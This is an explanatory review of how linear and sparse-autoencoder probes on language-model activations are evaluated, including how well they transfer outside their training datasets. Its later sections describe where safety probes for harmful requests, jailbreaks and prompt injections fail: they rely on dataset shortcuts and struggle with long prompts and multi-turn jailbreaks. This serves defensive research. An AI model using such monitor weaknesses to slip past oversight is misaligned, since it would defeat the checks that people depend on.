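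Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones. They used a single dataset, about biological weapons, and their baseline took the maximum of each activation dimension, which works poorly. A researcher who happened to choose one of the nine datasets above would also have found an advantage for SAEs, but a better baseline would have removed it in most cases.

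Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that this does not necessarily contradict the result on 113 tasks, because the studies use different latents, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one of Gallifant's changes, recording only whether each latent exceeds a threshold, and found that it made their SAE probes worse.

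### SAEs with random parts

Even a clear win for one SAE over another would be hard to interpret if an SAE that had learned little could score almost as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by restricting the training of an SAE's encoder, which determines when each latent is active, or its decoder, which gives each latent a direction for rebuilding the activation. They either froze one of these parts at random values and trained the rest, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

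On SAEBench's sparse probing tasks, using the single best latent, the best frozen version scored 0.69 and the fully trained SAE 0.72. Those figures are for one SAE design at one layer. The table gives average accuracies for two designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, with the better of two ways of drawing the random values where the researchers tried both:

| Model and layer | Design | Fully trained | Random decoder | Decoder kept near random | Random encoder |
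|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | JumpReLU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | BatchTopK | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | JumpReLU | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | JumpReLU | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

One interpretation is that SAEs learn little. Korznikov and colleagues found some support for this using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two versions, where some features are much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

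The other reading is that the probing tasks don't distinguish good latents from poor ones. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents, and the experimenter uses the labels to pick the best latent. With so many candidates, some will match "sport" or "nurse" fairly well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues favour this reading and describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a judgment on SAEs.

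The frozen versions are only partly random, though. A sparse probe reads the latents, which the encoder computes, and an SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder. When the encoder was random too, accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.12. The limit on the decoder was also loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to the starting direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.

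The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of the 30 sparse probing comparisons, with three training runs each. The tasks therefore detect some learning, but the gap at layer 12 is only 0.03, so a modest improvement in SAE design could easily go unnoticed.

As a different check, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with random weights. Those SAEs did much worse on sparse probing than SAEs trained on the finished model, and roughly as badly as raw activation values. Sparse probing can therefore show whether the language model has learned anything, but it is less useful for measuring how well an SAE has captured what the model learned.

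### Benchmarks where the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids the uncertainty about labels by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The benchmark matches each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and calculates how well the latent detects that feature.

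The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. Part of the gap comes from supervision, since the logistic regression was trained with many labels and the SAEs with none. But the features here are linear directions by design, which is the situation SAEs are meant for. The gap can't be due to wrong labels or to concepts that the model stores in some other form.

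This benchmark also separates SAE designs much more clearly than probing on text does. Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct the activation from small groups of latents as well as from the full set, detected features best but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed activations well but detected features poorly.

Text-based tests also show differences between designs, but mostly on measures other than probing accuracy. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of eight metrics over the usual range of sparsity, leading by 30 to 40% on some, but all the designs scored within a narrow range on sparse probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on their tasks and found that newer ones did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant amount. Equal average probing accuracy is therefore poor evidence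 that two SAEs are equally good.

Studies can rank methods differently even when the true features are known. When Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with their own training settings, Matryoshka SAEs came last of four designs at recovering features. They also measured recovery differently from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn that real models may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate.

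### Tasks with no room for improvement

If every method already scores 1.000 on half of a suite, the average shows only half of a new method's improvement on the other half. In the scores that Kantamneni and colleagues list, logistic regression on the last token has an AUC of at least 0.990 on 21 of 46 tasks. Its lead over an SAE probe on the same token averages 0.015 across all 46 tasks, but 0.004 on those 21 and 0.025 on the other 25.

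The choice of metric can also create a ceiling. Logistic regression on SynthSAEBench has an average AUC of 0.9999, which leaves almost no room for a better method to score higher, but its F1 of 0.974 leaves some.

An average also counts equal gains in AUC equally, even though they can mean different things. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the share of positive-negative pairs that a probe ranks wrongly, from 2% to 1%, while going from 0.62 to 0.63 reduces it only from 38% to 37%. The second gain could easily come from noise in a badly labelled dataset.

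### Twenty-one tasks that count as two

In a suite of 113 tasks, 21 involve detecting whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase. An SAE that happens to have good latents for fixed phrases will probably do well on most of the 21, so the suite provides fewer than 113 independent pieces of evidence.

Let $d_i$ be one method's lead over another on task $i$. If there are $n$ such leads, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

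$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

Independent tasks would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the related tasks carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{21}{1 + 20 \times 0.5} \approx 1.9$$

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption chosen for illustration. The 21 tasks would count as 7 independent tasks at a correlation of 0.1, and as 1.1 at 0.9. At 0.5, even a thousand phrases would count as fewer than two independent tasks, and treating the 21 phrases as independent would make the standard error of their average too small by a factor of about 3.3.

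### Reporting results by family

The table groups the 46 tasks by source and subject before averaging, which makes the problem easier to see. It compares logistic regression with an SAE probe on 128 latents. Both use only the last token, and "equal" means equal to three decimal places.

| Family | Tasks | Ordinary probe better / equal / worse | Its average lead in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, people, artworks and headlines | 10 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 0.014 |
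| Two-word phrases | 7 | 3 / 4 / 0 | 0.001 |
| Questions, everyday reasoning and ethics | 7 | 5 / 1 / 1 | 0.019 |
| Spam, abuse, clickbait, fake and machine-written text | 6 | 5 / 1 / 0 | 0.012 |
| News and medical texts by subject | 4 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 0.025 |
| People in Wikidata | 3 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 0.019 |
| GLUE sentence pairs | 3 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 0.044 |
| Emotions in tweets | 2 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 0.033 |
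| AG News | 2 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0.000 |
| Athletes | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.007 |
| Source code | 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.000 |

The SAE probe does worst on the GLUE pairs, where the model has to compare two texts. On phrases, both it and the ordinary probe are close to perfect. Someone choosing a probe for sentence pairs would learn more from the GLUE row than from the overall average.

The SAE probes' win rate of 2.2% doesn't show how many of the other results were ties. They won once, tied nine times and lost 36 times, often by very little.

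An interval around the average should also account for the families. Treating the 46 tasks as independent gives an average lead of 0.015, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.010 to 0.021. Averaging within each family first, then treating the 11 families as independent, gives an average lead of 0.016, with an interval of about 0.006 to 0.025. The second interval is about three-quarters wider but still excludes zero, so the ordinary probe's advantage at the last token doesn't depend on counting related tasks separately. The limits are approximate because there are only 11 families and another researcher might group the tasks differently.

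Published intervals often don't account for the choice of datasets. Delisle and Tan report the average difference between two kinds of SAE over four tasks, with 95% intervals from resampling the test examples. These intervals show how much the result might change with other film reviews or news items from the same datasets, but not how much it would change with four different tasks. Two of their tasks, SST-2 and Amazon Polarity, both concern whether a review is positive.

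## Whether a probe works outside its own dataset

Even when results are averaged over 113 tasks, the test items come from the same datasets as the training items. Someone who uses a probe to flag dangerous requests to a chatbot will apply it to texts from other sources, where it may do much worse.

### Why a random split misses shortcuts

Researchers usually test a probe by shuffling a dataset and holding out part of it. Any shortcut in the dataset is then about equally common in both parts. Suppose the presence or absence of a final full stop predicts the label for 95% of the items. A probe that uses only the full stop will score about 95% on the held-out part, and a larger test set will only make that estimate more precise. In texts from another source, the full stop might predict the label only half the time, and the same probe would score 50%.

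Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separates headlines published during Obama's presidency from other headlines with an AUC of 0.782, but it seems to respond to strings of numbers and mathematical notation. They measured the AUC on held-out headlines, and this test did not reveal that the latent probably has nothing to do with Obama.

A better test changes the kind of input while keeping the labelling rule the same, which is known as covariate shift:

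$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

If the labelling rule changes along with the dataset, a drop in the score is harder to attribute to the probe. The transfer from ISOT to LIAR has this problem because ISOT labels articles by publisher and LIAR labels single statements by truth.

An experimenter can create a shift by altering the test texts while keeping their labels correct. If the score drops, the alteration caused it, but the test covers only changes that somebody thought of. A second dataset for the same concept differs in many ways at once, including ones nobody thought of, so it's a tougher test, but the cause of a failure is harder to identify. With several datasets for one concept, an experimenter can also train the probe on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset.

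### Eight shifted datasets and a living room

Kantamneni and colleagues also expected SAE probes to help under covariate shift, which they tested on eight of their tasks:

- For CoLA and QNLI, they used existing test sets from GLUE-X, which contains "extreme" versions of GLUE tasks.
- For three tasks, they changed the language of the texts.
- For three tasks about historical figures, they altered the form of the names or used cartoon characters instead.

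The probes were trained on the original data and tested on 300 shifted examples per task. Only a single SAE probe and logistic regression were compared, because validation items from the original dataset can't show which of many methods will do best on shifted texts. The SAE probe's performance often dropped more than logistic regression's, and its average score was lower.

One possible reason was that the SAE probe relied on irrelevant latents. To check this, the researchers took three tasks on which the probe had done badly and reduced each task's probe to its eight best latents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 for the "living room" task and 0.052 for QNLI, far less than the shift had lowered it. The paper is inconsistent about the third task, identifying politicians.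 It reports a rise of 0.077 after pruning but concludes that the probe needs all eight latents.

The relevant latents seem to have failed. For the "living room" task, the latent that o1 ranked first was described as responding to mentions of living rooms. This latent alone had an AUC of 0.99 on the original English texts and 0.64 on the same texts in French. Kantamneni and colleagues then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and didn't respond to the French.

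The original task could not have revealed this. Its negatives rule out a latent that detects only one of the two words, but they are all in English. The translation also changed the task somewhat, because the original label records whether a text contains a certain English phrase, while French often uses the single word "salon". A detector for the English phrase works well on the original task, so the AUC of 0.64 counts against the broader claim that the latent represents living rooms, as its description suggests.

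### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers often try to work out what a neuron responds to by reading the texts that activate it most, but their conclusion can depend on which texts they search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. Among the questions in QQP, neuron 221 responded most to ones about the meaning of a song. Among the Wikipedia sentences in QNLI, its top sentences began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

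Each of these patterns would have looked convincing on its own. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of sets. A linear probe's weights also define a direction, so the texts with the highest probe scores in one dataset are weak evidence of what the probe detects in general.

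Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the collections. A linear classifier could easily identify which collection most sentences came from using BERT's activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region of the activation space in each collection. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction tend to have something in common, whatever the direction represents.

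They also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word. It happened in both the novels and the QNLI sentences for only 7.4% of pairs, not much more than the 6% expected if the two collections were unrelated. For most of those pairs, the word's frequency rose in both collections or fell in both, so some directions have a meaning that holds across datasets, but many others appear to have a meaning only within one.

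*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that studying neurons that promote one particular next word and searching a varied corpus such as the Pile both reduce the risk of the illusion. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all come from one kind of text.

Automatic descriptions of SAE latents may be misleading in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o had described it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

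### Classifying without labels from the dataset

An ordinary probe is trained on labelled examples, usually from the same dataset used to test it. The activation oracles of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues need no labels from the test dataset, because a plain-English question specifies what to look for. The researchers trained them partly on seven classification datasets and tested them on seven others, including AG News (headlines labelled by topic) and a language-identification task. For each text, the oracle received one activation, from just before the end.

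The oracles did better on the unseen datasets than the same models without this training, which were close to chance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues think these models mostly had trouble with the prompt format. The oracles also beat a version trained only to answer questions about a chatbot's instructions, which is unsurprising because that version wasn't trained on classification. Adding more kinds of training task generally improved the results.

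An oracle that has never seen labels from AG News can't have learned a quirk of those labels, such as a difference in article length between topics. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that the activation contains the topic than an ordinary probe's success would be. But the oracle may be able to reconstruct some of the article's words from even a single activation, so its success isn't evidence that the model represents the topic as a separate concept.

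### Measuring how well a probe will transfer

If two probes for the same concept come from different datasets, one might compare them by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that this says little about whether one probe will work on the other's data. They recommend a measure that takes the activations into account:

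$$r(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

Here $u$ is the weight vector of the transferred probe, $v$ is the weight vector of a probe trained on the target dataset, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the target dataset. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target texts. Ordinary cosine similarity leaves out $\Sigma$, so a difference between the probes counts equally whether the activations vary a lot or very little in that direction.

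They used ten datasets on truthfulness and deception, six on gender, and a general group that includes AG News, DBpedia-14, film reviews, RTE and yes/no questions. For each pair, they split the target dataset in half. One half served to train the target probe and estimate $\Sigma$, and the other to measure the AUC of the transferred probe. The table shows how much of the variation in that AUC a straight line explains, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B:

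| Datasets | Mahalanobis similarity ($R^2$) | Ordinary cosine similarity ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and deception | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| General classification and questions | 0.936 | 0.057 |

The relation also held at three other layers and in two smaller models. Ying and colleagues explain why it is so close to a straight line. Suppose the target dataset is balanced and the transferred probe's scores follow a bell curve within each class. Let $s$ be the distance between the two class averages, in standard deviations. If the target probe separates its own training data almost perfectly, then

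$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities level off as $s$ grows, and the two curves nearly cancel. A correlation of 0.2 between the probes gives an AUC of 0.61, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.79, and one of 0.8 gives 0.97.

A high $R^2$ means that the measure tracks how well probes transfer, even if they transfer poorly. Computing the measure requires labels from the target dataset, and anyone who has those can test the probe directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. Ying and colleagues found that the fit is worse when the target probe just uses the difference between the class averages ($R^2$ of 0.79) and in simulations with very uneven classes (0.84).

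### Harmful requests and the datasets they come from

Developers would like to use probes to detect harmful requests, and the published scores for such probes are often nearly perfect. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, combined one dataset of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts and trained a linear probe on the last token's activation. With a random split, it was right more than 98% of the time. They then tested it on three datasets it had not seen. Each of these contains only one class, so accuracy on them is simply the share of harmless prompts that the probe accepted or of harmful prompts that it caught. The table shows four of their fourteen combinations:

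| Model | Harmful prompts in training | Random split (%) | Dolly: harmless accepted (%) | HarmBench: harmful caught (%) | AdvBench: harmful caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

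In all fourteen, the probe flagged fewer than half of the harmful prompts in either unseen dataset. These figures depend on a fixed cut-off. A probe that flags no harmful prompts at that cut-off might still score them higher than harmless ones, in which case moving the cut-off would help, but choosing the right one requires labelled examples from the new source.

A text-only baseline could have indicated the problem. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases in each class, scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on the random splits, mostly above 0.95. When all the harmful prompts come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, any feature that distinguishes the datasets predicts the label.

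The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of a set of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. They flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless prompts that GPT-4o made by rewriting harmful ones with the same grammar.

When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time on four of the datasets. The models can evidently recognise harm, so the probes failed because of what they learned from their training data.

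### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Training on more datasets should make it harder for a probe to rely on the quirks of any one of them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The malicious ones include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails that an AI agent reads. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, then compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, with leaving out one dataset at a time:

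| Model | AUC, datasets mixed | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The right-hand column pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which may be on slightly different scales. That would lower the pooled AUC even if each probe ranked its own items well. But on each of the six datasets that have their own test sets, Llama's probe was also 1 to 25 points less accurate when its training data left out that dataset.

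An average also doesn't show how unpredictable the failures are. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the prompt injections in a dataset it wasn't trained on, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

Eleven of the 17 datasets each contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to know the label. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy from SAE latents and 89.1% from the activations themselves.

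Fomin looked for the latents responsible by checking how a probe's weights change when one dataset is missing. If $w_j$ is the weight on latent $j$ with all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the retention of the latent is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that the weight depends little on any single dataset. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights in Llama, 14 lost more than half of their weight when one of the datasets was left out. But removing those 14 latents changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so they can't account for the gap on their own.

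Removing the directions that best identify the datasets made detection on unseen datasets 1.75 points worse on average, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. The best of the seven remedies Fomin tried gained 0.7 points.

A probe that transfers poorly can still be useful, because the alternatives have gaps too. On unseen datasets, Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.0% for LlamaGuard, a language model trained to filter harmful content. The probe caught more jailbreaks than LlamaGuard (59.5% vs. 28.9%) but fewer plainly harmful requests (64.7% vs. 97.4%).

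### Probes that transferred better

Better training data can make a probe work much better outside its own dataset. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as ones about medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to generate about 8,000 training texts. It first generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then similar messages for both, in four languages and several tones and lengths. The researchers dropped texts that a word-count classifier could identify too easily from words like "minor" or "trivial".

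The probes were tested on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations with AI assistants and posts about mental health. The best probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUC above 0.91, far better than a word-frequency classifier trained on the same synthetic texts, so vocabulary from the training data can't account for the result. Both classes of training text also came from the same process, so the probes couldn't learn to separate them by source dataset. This probably explains much of the contrast with the harmful-prompt probes.

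The test was easier than it might have been because GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the outside datasets, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous items. An AUC of 0.91 still leaves many errors. At a cut-off that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model given the same task. The probe did badly on the mental-health posts, for reasons that McKenzie and colleagues could not identify, and it flagged a harmless question about food delivery because of the phrase "emergency exit". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new source improved the probes considerably.

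Google DeepMind now uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) test probes only on datasets that differ in kind from the training and validation data. The negative examples include legitimate cybersecurity questions, which look much like harmful ones.

Length caused the most trouble. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts directly would have cost more than ten times as much. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage almost to nothing in a long prompt. Probes that learn which tokens to read had the opposite problem and raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues got better results by taking the highest value anywhere in the prompt:

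$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,\left(v_h \cdot y_j\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small neural network has processed it, and each of the $H$ vectors $v_h$ detects a different sign of misuse. This design handled the change in length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle the other shifts. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro were when classifying the prompts directly, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult.

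### What classic datasets predict about safety uses

A high score on AG News is almost no evidence that a probe for harmful requests will work in practice, since even a high score on harmful requests from the datasets the probe was trained on is weak evidence. Classic datasets might still predict which methods are best, and a few of these studies allow a rough check of whether they do.

Logistic regression on activations did better on average than SAE probes across the 113 tasks. Fomin found the same for attack detection with Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUC on unseen datasets was 0.912 for activations and 0.838 for SAE latents, though the two probes used different layers. With Gemma-3-27B, however, the SAE probe was about eight points more accurate.

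Results on which tokens to read are also mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly read the last token, which worked well on their tasks, but McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently badly on high-stakes conversations. McKenzie and colleagues preferred a probe that learns which tokens to read, a design Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced on classic datasets. The same design later raised false alarms on Gemini's long prompts. Testing on the 113 tasks could not have revealed this problem, because their texts stop at 1,024 tokens.

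These are only a few comparisons, and each one changes the model or the kind of text as well as the concept. A proper test would use the same models to rank many probing methods on classic datasets and on unseen safety datasets, then check how closely the rankings agree.
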